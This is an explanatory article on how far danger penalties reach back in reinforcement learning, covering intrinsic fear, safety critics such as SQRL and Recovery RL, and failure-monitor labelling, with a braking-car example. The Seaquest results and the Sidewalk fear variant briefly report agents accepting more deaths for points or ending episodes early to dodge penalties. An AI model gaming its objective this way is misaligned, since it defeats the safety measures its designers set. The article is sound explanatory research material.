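# How far back a danger penalty reaches: fear horizon, safety discount and penalty weight in reinforcement learning

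## Rare catastrophes and the need to warn an agent early

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called the agent, to make a sequence of decisions by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment such as a video game, a robot simulator or a road, receives a score for what happens, and adjusts its behaviour to increase that score. This works well when mistakes are frequent and do little harm, but badly when one kind of mistake is rare and disastrous, because the agent gets few chances to learn from it, and each comes after the damage is done. Some methods therefore give the agent a penalty or an alarm some steps before the disaster, while it can still turn away. The *fear horizon* is the number of steps before a disaster at which that warning still has an effect.

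### The basic vocabulary

*Introduction to Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reduces any learning problem of this kind to three signals between an agent and its environment. The *state* describes the situation at one moment, such as a car's speed and its distance to whatever is ahead. The *action* is what the agent does in that state, and the *reward* is the number it gets back. A *policy* is the rule the agent uses to pick an action in each state, and training changes that rule.

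An agent that looked only at the next reward would plan nothing, so its objective is the *discounted return*, the sum of all later rewards with each one shrunk according to how far off it lies:

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots = r_t + \gamma G_{t+1}$$

The factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, is the *task discount*. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward of 1 counts for 0.86 now if it is 15 steps away and 0.84 if it is 17 steps away (Murphy, 2024, *Reinforcement Learning*). Murphy also interprets $1-\gamma$, more intuitively, as the chance that the episode ends at the next step. An agent with $\gamma = 0.95$ then expects to last about 20 steps, or 2 seconds if each step takes a tenth of a second.

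The *value function* gives the return the agent can expect from a state if it follows its policy from there on. The *Q function* gives the expected return for a state and a first action, so an agent with a good Q function can take the action with the highest expected return.

The agent has to estimate these numbers, and most algorithms do it by *bootstrapping*, which means updating the estimate at one state from the current estimate at the next. *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues, 2016) starts from Q-learning, in which each update moves the estimate for the present state and action toward the reward just received plus $\gamma$ times the highest estimate for any action at the next state. The agent can therefore learn from a single step without waiting for the run to end. However, it is learning from estimates that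 may be wrong, and a distant event affects the estimate at an earlier state only after it has changed the estimates at the states in between.

### Why a penalty at the crash is a weak signal

The obvious way to teach an agent not to crash is to attach a large negative reward to crashing. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2016), in *Safe, Multi-Agent, Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*, calculated how large that penalty must be for a car that learns to overtake. Suppose ordinary runs score between −1 and 1, a run with an accident scores $-r$, and accidents happen with probability $p$. Accidents then lower the average score by $pr$. If $pr$ is negligible, a learner may do better on average by driving recklessly and completing more overtakes. To hold the accident probability down to $p$, $r$ must be much larger than $1/p$.

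If $p$ is one in a billion, the penalty $r$ must be far above a billion, but the variance of the score grows roughly as $pr^2$. With $r$ at ten billion, accidents lower the average score by 10 points, while individual scores have a standard deviation of more than 300,000. The learner has to detect the 10-point difference in that noise, and on average it drives a billion runs before it sees one accident. Shalev-Shwartz and his co-authors concluded that no numerical trick would fix this, so they moved safety out of the learned part of the system and into a planner with hard constraints.

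Their calculation uses the accident rate that a finished system should have. A beginner crashes far more often, so it has plenty of crashes to learn from early in training. As the agent becomes safer, it has fewer dangerous moments to learn from, which is part of what Liu and Feng (2024) mean by the title *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles*. Their earlier preprint, Liu and Feng (2022), *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles*, reports that at the safety level of human drivers, collecting one fatal accident takes about 100 million miles of driving.

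The preprint also shows that if only a fraction $\rho$ of the training data is relevant to adjusting the policy for safety, estimating that adjustment from all the data gives at least $1/\rho$ times the variance of estimating it from the relevant part alone. If one part in a million is relevant, the variance is at least a million times as high. The result rests on an independence assumption that Liu and Feng expect to hold mainly at the beginning of training. Picking out the relevant data is hard. Crashes alone are not enough, because near misses show what successful avoidance looks like. Even a run that ends in a crash may contain a long uneventful stretch that is not relevant. A fear horizon is in effect a rule for where that stretch ends.

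An agent can also forget a danger after learning to avoid it. Lipton and colleagues studied deep Q-networks, which replace a table of Q values with a neural network and train it on a store of past steps. Once the agent has stopped crashing, the crashes drop out of the store, the network's estimates drift, and the agent returns to the danger. They argue that a large negative reward does not prevent this. Their demonstration is a toy game in which a player on a hill earns more the higher it stands, but dies if it goes over the edge. The network quickly learns to stop short of the edge, but after further training it always moves toward it.

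The same researchers showed the network its catastrophes more often than they would come up by chance, and it did no better than the ordinary version. They took this as a sign that the agent needs some notion of a danger zone around the catastrophe. They report the comparison in one sentence, without figures, so it is suggestive at best.

Even a frequent and well-remembered penalty comes late. The raw safety signal is 1 in a catastrophe and 0 everywhere else, so it is still 0 a metre before a collision, just as it was a kilometre before. In *Safety Optimized Reinforcement Learning via Multi-Objective Policy Optimization*, Honari, Tamizi and Najjaran (2024) don't put this signal straight into the reward because it is sparse and its immediate value means little.

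Bootstrapping can in principle carry the penalty back far enough to be useful, but this can take many crashes. Suppose the agent keeps a table of Q values and updates it once per step, in the order in which it drives. The first crash changes only the estimate for the last action before impact. The next crash can change the estimate for the action before that, so the penalty cannot reach an action 13 steps from the impact until the thirteenth crash at the earliest. In practice it takes longer, because Q-learning backs up the value of the *best* action at the next state. A bad value passes through a state only after the agent has found every action there to be bad. Ten metres from a wall at full speed, for example, it must also learn that braking does not help. Algorithms that replay stored steps need fewer fresh crashes, but the penalty still has to pass through the same chain of estimates.

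Lipton and colleagues point out that a tabular agent never forgets what it has learned about its environment and, under standard assumptions, converges on an optimal policy. With unlimited experience, such an agent would not need an early warning. The warning is useful in practice because agents rely on approximate estimates and encounter few disasters.

### Irrecoverable states and the point of no return

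How early an agent must be warned depends on when it loses its last chance to avoid a catastrophe. A *catastrophe state* is a state that the designer has marked as a failure to be avoided, such as a fall or a collision. An *irrecoverable state* is a state before the catastrophe from which every sequence of actions leads to one. The *point of no return* is the last moment at which some action still avoids the catastrophe.

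Thomas, Luo and Ma (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*, use essentially these definitions but call a catastrophe a "safety violation". The designer has to mark only the catastrophes, because listing the irrecoverable states would require knowing how the system moves, which is often what the agent is there to learn. Roboticists call an irrecoverable state an inevitable collision state. *Safe Low-Altitude Navigation in Steep Terrain with Fixed-Wing Aerial Vehicles* (2024) defines it for aircraft as a state from which every path the vehicle can physically fly eventually passes through forbidden space.

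Thomas and colleagues further assume that every irrecoverable state leads to catastrophe within some fixed number of steps, $H^*$, whatever the agent does. This rules out catastrophes that take arbitrarily long to arrive. The assumption fits a falling robot well, but a slow leak or a gradually accumulating debt less well. They also assume that the environment is deterministic. When chance plays a part, the probability of failure rises gradually, with no sharp line between recoverable and irrecoverable states.

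An agent can obey the constraints at every step and still reach a state from which a violation is unavoidable. Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) show this in *The Feasibility Theory of Constrained Reinforcement Learning* with a simulated emergency stop. Their controller uses a model of the vehicle to plan five steps ahead, which is too few to account for all the upcoming constraints. It pursues its objective at first, and by the fourth step it is braking as hard as it can but can no longer avoid a violation. A long enough look-ahead prevents this. A penalised agent learns from experience instead of planning with a model, but it can fail in the same way if it doesn't look far enough ahead.

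### A braking car

The example used throughout is a car driving at 20 m/s (72 km/h) toward a stationary obstacle. The car can brake at 8 m/s² and chooses an action 10 times a second, the same rate as Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues' driving agent. Any contact with the obstacle counts as a catastrophe.

The stopping distance is the square of the speed divided by twice the braking rate, which is 400/16 = 25 m. Stopping takes 20/8 = 2.5 seconds, or 25 steps. At this speed, the point of no return is therefore 25 m from the obstacle, and every closer state is irrecoverable.

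| Distance to obstacle | Steps to collision if the car drives on | Result of full braking from here |
|---|---|---|
| 30 m | 15 | stops 5 m short |
| 25 m | 12.5 | stops just at the obstacle |
| 24 m | 12 | collides after 20 steps, at 4 m/s |
| 20 m | 10 | collides after about 14 steps, at 9 m/s |
| 10 m | 5 | collides after about 6 steps, at 15 m/s |

In a run where the car never brakes, it covers 2 m per step, so it might make its decisions at 28 m, 26 m, 24 m and so on. Of these, 26 m is the last point at which braking would prevent the collision. That decision comes 13 steps before the collision, so a warning has to reach back about 13 steps along such a run to be useful.

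If the car brakes fully but starts a moment too late, just inside 25 m, it slows almost to a standstill and touches the obstacle after nearly 25 steps. This is the longest delay between a collision becoming unavoidable and happening, so the car's $H^*$ is about 25. This matches a remark by Thomas and colleagues, who use the example of a car approaching a pedestrian. They note that to foresee any avoidable collision, the agent never has to plan further ahead than the time it takes to stop.

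The gap between 13 and 25 comes entirely from how the agent drove on the way. Counting steps backward from a crash follows the run that the agent actually drove, and in the late-braking run the 13 steps before impact all come after the point of no return.

### Setting the horizon and using the signal

Designers set the fear horizon in two main ways. The first is a window of fixed length. For example, the intrinsic fear algorithm of Lipton and colleagues treats a set number of steps before each catastrophe as dangerous. The second is a discount, applied by a *safety critic*, which is a learned estimator of future failure. The critic reduces the weight of a failure by a constant factor for every step between it and the present. This factor is the *safety discount*, and it is separate from the task discount on reward.

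However the designer sets the horizon, the resulting signal has three common uses. The designer can subtract it from the reward or the learning target to make dangerous states less attractive, use it to reject actions whose estimated risk is too high, or use it to trigger a handover to a *recovery policy*, a separate policy meant to return the agent to safety. Thomas and colleagues compared their algorithm with methods of all three kinds.

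In *Avoiding Death through Fear Intrinsic Conditioning*, Sanchez and Sahin (2025) built an internal fear reward for environments whose terminal states carry large negative rewards but give the agent no feedback. Changing the threshold for triggering the fear response produced a range of behaviours, some of which they liken to anxiety disorders.

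## A fixed window: labelling the last steps before a catastrophe

The intrinsic fear algorithm is the standard example of a fear horizon set by counting steps. It was designed mainly to stop agents from repeating catastrophes they had already learned to avoid. The window was part of the remedy, and choosing a good horizon was a secondary concern.

### Why agents repeat catastrophes

The intrinsic fear paper went through more than one version between 2016 and 2018. One of them, *Combating Deep Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (Lipton, Kumar and colleagues, 2016), describes the relapse as a loop. Training on experience full of crashes produces a safe policy, which then collects nearly crash-free experience, and training on that experience produces an unsafe policy.

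The loop depends on *catastrophic forgetting*. A neural network stores everything it has learned in one shared set of weights, so updates on new data can overwrite what it learned from old data. Deep Q-networks train on a *replay buffer*, a store of past steps, and a larger buffer only delays the forgetting. Whether the network trains on the latest steps, a longer window of recent steps or all past experience, the share of crashes in its training data shrinks toward zero.

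Some of the researchers' colleagues suspected that the problem arose because Q-learning is *off-policy*, meaning that it evaluates the best available action even when the agent took a different one. This is a known source of instability. Lipton and colleagues therefore also trained a variant that evaluates the policy the agent actually follows, but it did not solve the problem.

In separate experiments on Atari games, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2018), in *Trial without Error*, combined four hours of human oversight with a supervised learning system that helped prevent catastrophes during training. This combination prevented all catastrophes of a simple kind. The ordinary reinforcement learner failed to do so, which they attributed to catastrophic forgetting.

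### The algorithm step by step

Intrinsic fear adds a second network, the *fear model*, to a deep Q-network. The designer supplies a catastrophe detector, which recognises a catastrophe once it has happened, and a *fear radius* $k_r$, the number of steps before a catastrophe that count as dangerous. Training then goes as follows:

1. The agent takes a step and stores it in the replay buffer, as usual.
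2. When a step ends in a catastrophe, the algorithm copies the $k_r$ states leading up to it into a danger buffer. The earlier states of the same run go into a safe buffer. If the run was shorter than $k_r$ steps, all its states go into the danger buffer.
3. After every step the fear model gets one small training batch, half from the danger buffer with the label 1 and half from the safe buffer with the label 0. From these it learns to output a number $F(s)$ between 0 and 1 for any state $s$.
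4. The Q-network also gets one update, toward a target from which the algorithm has subtracted the fear model's output.

The target in the last step is

$$y_t^{IF} = r_t + \max_{a'} Q(s_{t+1}, a') - \lambda F(s_{t+1})$$

where $\lambda$ is the *penalty weight* (the "fear factor" in the paper), which training phases in gradually. If the next state ends the run, the paper's pseudocode uses $r_t - \lambda$ instead, which amounts to setting the fear at its maximum.

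The task discount $\gamma$ is missing from this formula and from the pseudocode, although the ordinary Q-learning target earlier in the paper includes it. This is probably a mistake, because without $\gamma$ an agent that earned a positive reward at every step and never fell would have an infinite return, and its Q values would grow without limit. An implementer would put $\gamma$ back in front of the maximum and have to decide whether it also multiplies the fear term. With $\gamma = 0.99$, that choice changes the penalty by only 1%.

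The prose and the pseudocode also differ in how they fill the buffers. A minor difference is that the pseudocode puts $k_r + 1$ states into the danger buffer, one more than the prose does. More importantly, the prose adds states to the safe buffer only when a catastrophe occurs, while the pseudocode also adds them from runs that are going well. Under the prose's rule, both buffers stop changing once the agent stops crashing. The pseudocode keeps adding states from the agent's current safe driving, so the fear of a state can fade as the agent learns to pass through it unharmed.

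The fear radius sets where the penalty applies, but the fear horizon can extend further back. Bootstrapping can carry the penalty's effect to earlier states until it reaches one where the agent has a good way to avoid the catastrophe.

### What the labels mean

If the car from the previous section drives into an obstacle at 20 m/s without braking and the fear radius is 13, the danger buffer receives the states at 26 m, 24 m and so on down to 2 m, all with the label 1. The labels do not distinguish the state at 26 m, where the driver could still have stopped, from the state at 2 m, where nothing would have helped.

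The labels also don't depend on what caused the crash. If the car passed a parked van five steps before the impact, the view of the van goes into the danger buffer. After many crashes in different places, the classifier should learn to ignore vans, but after three or four it may not. If the mistake was a lane change 30 steps before the impact, that state goes into the safe buffer.

The fear model can still give graded answers, because one kind of state can end up in both buffers. If the car brakes at 26 m in some runs and not in others, and the safe buffer accepts successful runs, the state at 26 m carries both labels. The output then depends on how common the state is in each buffer. Let $p_D(s)$ be the share of the danger buffer taken up by state $s$, and $p_S(s)$ its share of the safe buffer. With half of each batch from either buffer and the usual log loss, a perfectly trained classifier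 outputs

$$F(s) = \frac{p_D(s)}{p_D(s) + p_S(s)}$$

The paper describes this output as the probability of a catastrophe within the radius, but the output can be far from the true probability. Suppose that runs last 1,000 steps, one run in 100 ends in a crash and the radius is 5. Then only 5 of every 100,000 states are dangerous. A state with $F(s) = 0.9$ makes up nine times as large a share of the danger buffer as of the safe buffer. If the buffers reflect all the agent's experience, the chance that such a state is within five steps of a crash is about 1 in 2,200.

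So $\lambda F(s)$ is not the expected cost of entering a state. The inflation comes from drawing half of every batch from the danger buffer, which keeps the fear model training on old crashes even when new ones become rare. This is how the method is supposed to escape the loop of forgetting. Lipton and colleagues add that the method works only if the fear model does not itself forget.

The paper's definition of danger also differs from what the algorithm records. The paper defines the distance between two states as the smallest number of steps that can lead from one to the other. A *danger state* is fewer than $k_r$ steps from some catastrophe by this measure, given prior knowledge that the best policy never comes that close. (On that assumption, with an accurate fear model, the penalty leaves the best policy unchanged.) The algorithm records the last steps of runs that ended in catastrophe,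 not every state from which one could soon follow.

A recorded run is one possible path to the catastrophe, so the shortest path cannot be longer. Every state in the danger buffer therefore fits the definition, to within one step. However, the buffer can miss other danger states. For example, a car that has stopped 1 m short of the obstacle could hit it ten steps later by accelerating at a gentle 2 m/s². With a radius of 13, this is a danger state, but the algorithm never records it as one if the car always stays put. The contents of the buffer depend on how the agent failed, and most of those failures come from its early, clumsy policies.

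The definition is also too broad to use literally in a noisy environment. If noise could in principle throw the agent any distance in one step, every state is one step from catastrophe. Counting back along real runs avoids this because it includes only the paths that actually occurred. Lipton and colleagues acknowledge that a milder version of the problem remains. Where a single action from any state is likely to cause a catastrophe, there is no danger zone to learn, and they expect the method might fail.

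### Adventure Seeker and three Atari games

In the toy hill game, *Adventure Seeker*, the player's position is a number between 0 and 1, and each run starts between 0.25 and 0.75. Each action moves the player 0.01 to the left or right, plus random noise with a standard deviation of 0.01. The reward at each step is the player's position. Going past either end of the hill is a catastrophe that ends the run.

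With a fear radius of 5, a player walking steadily uphill enters the danger zone at about 0.95, which is ample warning. A player who turns back there will fall on the next step only if the noise exceeds six standard deviations. Even at 0.99, turning back cuts the chance of falling on the next step from 50% to about 2%. A player can therefore usually escape until almost at the edge, and Lipton and colleagues chose the radius because a few steps' notice is enough.

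The ordinary deep Q-networks kept swinging between a nearly optimal policy and the fatal policy of always walking right. Across runs, they settled at a constant rate of catastrophes per step. All the networks with intrinsic fear stopped falling within 14 runs.

This result is striking, but the problem is very easy, and the result does not show which part of the method is responsible. Intrinsic fear both preserves the memory of crashes and extends the warning to the steps before them. The researchers tried showing the ordinary network more crashes, and this did not help, which suggests that memory alone is not enough. A fear model with a radius of one would be a cleaner test, since it would preserve the memory but give almost no advance warning.

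The Atari experiments used *Seaquest*, *Asteroids* and *Freeway*, with the loss of a life as the catastrophe and again a radius of 5. Cart-Pole, the other toy environment, needed a wider radius. In *Seaquest*, the player shoots fish under water and must surface for oxygen. In *Asteroids*, a ship shoots asteroids and must avoid hitting them. In *Freeway*, a chicken crosses a busy road. Intrinsic fear raised the reward in all three games.

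Higher scores did not always come with fewer catastrophes. In Seaquest, the agents with intrinsic fear scored much higher than the ordinary ones but lost lives about as often. They seem to have had fewer catastrophes early in training, then moved to a style of play that accepted more of them for more points. This is a failure as a safety result. The penalty was one term in a sum, so the agent went to dangerous places once it could earn enough there to outweigh the penalty.

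In Seaquest, a player can die by touching a fish or by running out of oxygen, and the algorithm uses the same radius to label the steps before either death. Five steps may be enough to dodge a fish, but a player deep under water probably needs more to reach the surface.

In Freeway, the agent scores only when the chicken gets all the way across the road. Over a few thousand episodes, an ordinary network exploring at random never scored, while the one with intrinsic fear improved rapidly. The penalty probably helped because it supplied feedback where the game gave none. The gain in reward is evidence of faster learning more than of safety.

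### Later ways of choosing what to fear

Sanchez and Sahin take their feared states from demonstrations, so the agent does not have to fail first. They recorded 38 short sequences in which an agent starts somewhere safe and approaches a terminal state within three actions, and 38 in which it moves in other directions. They trained a network with an external memory to tell the two apart. During reinforcement learning, the network compares the agent's last three states with the stored examples and outputs a probability that the agent is repeating the dangerous behaviour. If the probability exceeds a threshold, the algorithm adds a proportional penalty to the reward.

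The demonstrations thus fix the penalty's reach at about three steps. The threshold, which the researchers varied from 0.25 to 0.95, controls how closely the agent's behaviour must match an example to count as dangerous.

They tested this in Sidewalk, a simulated navigation task in which some states end the episode without any penalty. Episodes last at most 150 steps. The standard learning algorithm they built on, *proximal policy optimization* (PPO), averaged 115 steps without fear. Adding fear kept the agent alive somewhat longer at thresholds of 0.25 (129 steps) and 0.60 (135 steps), but not at 0.95 (108 steps). The agents still learned almost nothing of the task. Their average reward for reaching the goal was at most 0.001 at all three thresholds, against 0.77 for an offline method that relied on a predefined optimal policy.

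An older version of the method, which compared single images instead of sequences, did worse than no fear, at 61 steps. It penalised every step slightly, so the agent did best by ending the episode quickly, and it walked into the terminal state. Intrinsic fear could have the same problem. If $F$ is 0.1 everywhere and $\gamma$ is 0.99, an agent that lives on incurs $10\lambda$ in discounted penalties, while one that dies at once incurs $\lambda$. Whether dying is the better policy then depends on how much task reward the agent would lose.

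*Self-Aware Active Learning Enables Continual Improvement in Autonomous Driving* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) instead predicts danger forward from the present state. It trains a set of networks to predict the car's next state and how likely that state is to bring a collision or another violation, then runs these predictions a short way ahead. The fear signal is a weighted average of the predicted chance of a violation and the networks' uncertainty. A state that has never preceded a crash can therefore get a high fear signal simply because the networks cannot predict what follows it. As in intrinsic fear, the algorithm subtracts the signal from the value of the next state, but here it does so before applying the discount.

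In 100 held-out scenarios based on recorded traffic, altered to make the other vehicles more dangerous, the resulting policy collided in 13.2% of cases, compared with 43.8% for an ordinary reinforcement learner and 29.0% for an earlier fear-inspired method. Only part of this improvement can be attributed to the fear penalty, because the new system also handed control to an expert during training whenever fear was high and learned by imitating the expert.

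Failure monitors for robots raise an alarm instead of changing the reward, but their developers face the same labelling problem. Many of the robots run on *vision-language-action models*, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. One monitor, SAFE, labels every step of a failed run as a failure. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) criticises this because the robot's actions were normal before things went wrong, so the failure labels on those steps are noise. *ReAP* (2026) instead increases the label linearly from 0 at the start of a failed run to 1 at the end. This needs no marked failure time, but the slope depends on the length of the run, so the midpoint gets 0.5 whether the failure is 50 or 500 steps away.

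Labels can also mark the moment the trouble began. *DreamGuard* (2026), a monitor for language-model agents, uses the first proposed action that would cause a concrete hazard if carried out as this marker. Where the data lacked reliable step labels, a language model proposed them, two people reviewed them and the team settled disagreements. If the record showed no clear boundary, the team left the run out of its timing measurements.

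Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026) compare labelling rules directly in *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing*. They gave a language model videos of failed runs and had it mark the *onset*, the point at which the mistake becomes apparent or a human would take over. They then trained their monitor with four kinds of label, two of which used a window counted back from the onset instead of from the end of the run.

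The rules label the same run very differently. The table applies five of them to a failed run with states numbered 0 to 100. The mistake becomes apparent at state 60, and any window is 5 steps long.

| Labelling rule | State 10 | State 58 | State 80 | State 97 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Window before the end (Lipton and colleagues) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Every step of a failed run (SAFE) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
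| Straight-line rise (*ReAP*) | 0.10 | 0.58 | 0.80 | 0.97 |
| Window before the onset (Podolinsky and colleagues) | 0 | 1 | left out | left out |
| Whole stretch before the onset (Podolinsky and colleagues) | 1 | 1 | left out | left out |

Podolinsky and colleagues compared four labels on LIBERO-X, their largest benchmark, and got the best early detection from the last rule, which has no window. They argue that the monitor learns from states after the onset what a failed run looks like, when it needs to learn what a run looks like before it fails.

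This does not show that a penalised agent would do better without a window. The score counts any alarm before the onset as early, even one on the first step, and the only check on overcaution is the number of false alarms in successful runs. A monitor can therefore raise the alarm 50 steps too soon in a run that later fails without lowering its score. A penalised agent, however, would receive the penalty on each of those 50 steps and would learn to avoid states where nothing had yet gone wrong.

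## A discount: how a safety critic fades the warning with distance

A safety critic's warning fades with distance at a rate that depends on the safety discount, whereas a fear radius has a sharp cutoff. The fear horizon ends where the critic's value falls below the level at which the agent reacts.

### The critic's equation

Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to be Safe*, proposed a method called SQRL, short for safety Q-functions for reinforcement learning. The designer supplies only an indicator $I(s)$, which equals 1 if the state $s$ is a catastrophe and 0 otherwise. A catastrophe ends the run. For a state and an action, the critic estimates the discounted sum of the indicator from now on:

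$$Q_{\text{safe}}(s_t,a_t)=\mathbb{E}\left[I(s_t)+\gamma_s I(s_{t+1})+\gamma_s^2 I(s_{t+2})+\dots\right]$$

Here $\gamma_s$ is the safety discount, and $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over chance in the environment and the agent's future actions under its policy. Because the run ends at the first catastrophe, at most one indicator can be 1. The sum is $\gamma_s^N$ if the catastrophe comes after $N$ steps, and 0 if it never comes.

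To learn from single steps, the algorithm needs a version of this sum that links one state to the next. If the present state is a catastrophe, the value is 1 and nothing follows. If it isn't, the first term is 0, and the remaining terms are $\gamma_s$ times the sum as it would look from the next state $s'$ with the next action $a'$. Both cases fit in one line:

$$Q_{\text{safe}}(s,a)=I(s)+(1-I(s))\,\gamma_s\,\mathbb{E}\left[Q_{\text{safe}}(s',a')\right]$$

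This is the critic's *Bellman equation*, an equation that relates a state's value to the values of its successors. Training repeatedly moves the critic's estimate toward the right-hand side. This is bootstrapping, as in Q-learning, except that $a'$ is an action the policy would take rather than the best one available.

If a catastrophe is certain, the value $n$ steps before it is $\gamma_s^n$. With a discount of 0.7, the values going backward from the catastrophe are 1, 0.70, 0.49, 0.34, 0.24, 0.17, 0.12 and 0.08. Srinivasan and colleagues say they use the discount to limit how far back the failure signal spreads.

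The critic's values also depend on which policy it evaluates. If its training data come from a reckless early policy, it rates even a cautious action as dangerous, because reckless actions followed it. SQRL therefore trains the critic on recent runs in which the critic filtered the agent's actions. The implementation, however, draws the next action $a'$ from the unfiltered policy, because early in training the critic rejected most actions, including good ones.

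### From a threshold to a horizon

SQRL rejects an action if the critic's value for it exceeds the safety threshold $\varepsilon$. It therefore rejects an action that leads to a certain catastrophe in $n$ steps as long as $\gamma_s^n$ is above $\varepsilon$. Setting the two equal and taking logarithms gives the fear horizon:

$$n=\frac{\ln \varepsilon}{\ln \gamma_s}$$

rounded down to a whole number of steps. SQRL's default settings are a discount of 0.7 and a threshold of 0.1, which give 6.5, so the horizon is 6 steps. For one environment, Drunk Spider, the discount is 0.65 and the horizon is 5 steps.

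The agent first trains in a setting where failures are tolerable, then moves to a harder version of the task with the critic already in place. In this second phase, it samples several actions from its policy, discards those whose critic value is above the threshold and picks among the rest. If none are left, it takes the action with the lowest critic value. A penalty in the objective also trains the policy to propose acceptable actions. Srinivasan and colleagues tuned both the discount and the threshold in the first phase because testing bad values in the second would be unsafe.

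SQRL was tested on a four-legged robot learning to walk faster, a robotic hand turning a cube, and a task called Drunk Spider. In Drunk Spider, an agent with noisy movements can cross a narrow bridge between two lava pits or take a long detour. The walking robot fell in about 5% of runs while learning, about a third as often as one trained without the critic. A six-step warning was enough to prevent many falls, even though runs could last 500 steps. The hand dropped the cube less often with SQRL than with any other method, but an ordinary learner turned it better. None of these comparisons varied the discount.

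One experiment did vary the threshold. In Drunk Spider, the agent took the detour at a threshold of 0.05 and crossed the bridge at 0.2. Srinivasan and colleagues interpret the threshold as the amount of risk the agent will accept, but changing it also changes the horizon. At a discount of 0.65, a threshold of 0.05 gives a horizon of 6 steps and a threshold of 0.2 gives 3. So the experiment can't show whether the agent crossed because it tolerated more risk or because it noticed the lava later. A fairer test would pair the threshold of 0.2 with a discount of 0.79, which restores the 6-step horizon.

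The critic's value combines how likely a failure is with how far away it is. With a discount of 0.7, a value of 0.34 can mean a certain failure three steps away or a 49% chance of failure on the next step. The horizon formula holds only when failure is certain. If the chance of failure is $p$, the agent reacts only while $p\gamma_s^n$ is above the threshold, so under SQRL's default settings a 50% chance of failure has a horizon of 4 steps instead of 6.

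### Handing over to a recovery policy

*Recovery RL* (Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2020) uses the same critic but trains two policies. The task policy is trained to maximize reward. When the critic's value for the task policy's proposed action exceeds the threshold, a recovery policy, trained only to minimize the critic's value, acts instead.

Both the critic and the recovery policy learn from recorded violations before the task begins. For the first navigation task, the researchers repeatedly steered the agent into the nearest obstacle and collected 8,000 steps, 455 of which contained a violation. During the task, the algorithm stores each outcome under the action that the task policy proposed, even if the recovery policy replaced that action. Without this relabelling, the task policy rarely succeeded, because it could not learn what its proposals led to.

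The recovery policy can be model-free or model-based. The model-free form learns directly which action lowers the critic's value, while the model-based form learns to predict the next states and plans ahead to minimize the critic's value. The supplement lists a discount and a threshold for each task, and the horizons in this table are calculated from the formula.

| Task | Model-free: discount, threshold | Horizon | Model-based: discount, threshold | Horizon |
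|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation 1 | 0.80, 0.30 | 5 | 0.80, 0.30 | 5 |
| Navigation 2 | 0.65, 0.20 | 3 | 0.65, 0.20 | 3 |
| Maze | 0.50, 0.15 | 2 | 0.50, 0.15 | 2 |
| Object extraction | 0.75, 0.25 | 4 | 0.85, 0.35 | 6 |
| Object extraction, moving obstacle | 0.85, 0.35 | 6 | 0.85, 0.25 | 8 |
| Maze from images | 0.65, 0.10 | 5 | 0.60, 0.05 | 5 |
| Obstacle avoidance, physical robot | 0.55, 0.05 | 5 | not run | – |

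(The supplement prints the model-free threshold for the image maze as "0, 1". This is almost certainly a misprint for 0.1, the value it gives for other methods on that task.)

The discounts range from 0.50 to 0.85, but all the horizons lie between 2 and 8 steps. A discount of 0.80 with a threshold of 0.30 reaches as far as a discount of 0.55 with a threshold of 0.05. When failure is uncertain, however, the recovery policy takes over if the chance of failure on the next step is above 38% with the first setting and above 9% with the second.

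Thananjeyan and colleagues tuned these values for the ratio of task successes to violations. The resulting values suit the tasks they tuned on. In the two navigation tasks, for example, the agent sets its velocity directly and has almost no momentum, so a few steps' warning is enough. A vehicle with a long stopping distance would need more warning.

*MESA* (Luo, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021), a later method built on Recovery RL, has a somewhat longer horizon. It adapts the critic to robots whose mechanics have changed, for instance through a disabled joint. Its default safety discount of 0.8 and threshold of 0.1 give a horizon of 10 steps. For a simulated four-legged robot, the paper raises the threshold to 0.3, which cuts the horizon to 5 steps. The task discount in the same experiments is 0.99, which leaves a reward ten steps ahead with 90% of its weight, while the safety discount of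 0.8 leaves a failure at that distance with 11%.

### What the braking car needs

The car from the first section, driving at 20 m/s, needs a warning 13 steps before it would collide without braking. With a threshold of 0.1, the discount must satisfy $\gamma_s^{13}=0.1$, which gives about 0.84. SQRL's default discount of 0.7 would first warn the car 6 steps before impact, when it is 12 m away and can no longer stop.

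This calculation assumes that the critic evaluates a policy that keeps driving. Suppose it instead evaluates a policy that brakes fully from the next step on. If the car drives on at 26 m, it reaches 24 m, and full braking from there ends in a collision 20 steps later. The mistake at 26 m is then 21 steps before the collision. With a discount of 0.84, its value is only 0.03, which is below the threshold of 0.1, so the filter allows it. To reject it, the filter would need a discount of about 0.90.

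A policy that delays the collision therefore weakens the warning about the mistake that made it unavoidable. But evaluating a careful policy also makes the warning more precise. At 28 m the car can drive on for one more step and still stop in time, so a critic that evaluates a careful policy gives driving on a value of 0. If the critic evaluated a policy that never brakes, a discount of 0.90 would trigger warnings from 42 m, well before they were needed. SQRL trains its critic on filtered runs, which moves it toward evaluating a careful policy.

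### The discount as a chance of stopping

As with the task discount, $1-\gamma_s$ can be read as the chance that the run ends at each step, here without harm. The critic's value is then the probability that the catastrophe happens before this imaginary ending. With a discount of 0.7, the run has a 30% chance of ending at each step. A car 13 steps from a certain collision therefore gets a value of only about 0.01, because the run almost always ends before the car crashes.

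A discounted failure probability therefore understates danger, especially when the danger is distant. Thananjeyan and colleagues note that with a discount of 1 the critic would give the true probability of ever failing. Srinivasan and colleagues prove that, under idealised assumptions, their filter keeps the *discounted* probability below the threshold. With their default settings, a certain failure seven steps away has a discounted probability of 0.08, which is still below the threshold. They also assume that every safe state has an action that can lead to another safe state. In a deterministic environment, this assumption rules out irrecoverable states, so a warning one step before the catastrophe would be enough.

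The threshold does limit near-term risk. Any failure within $n$ steps contributes at least $\gamma_s^n$ to the average, so if the critic's value is at most $\varepsilon$, the chance of failing within $n$ steps is at most $\varepsilon/\gamma_s^n$. With SQRL's default settings, this limit is 14% for one step, 29% for three and 85% for six. From seven steps on, it is above 100% and so gives no protection.

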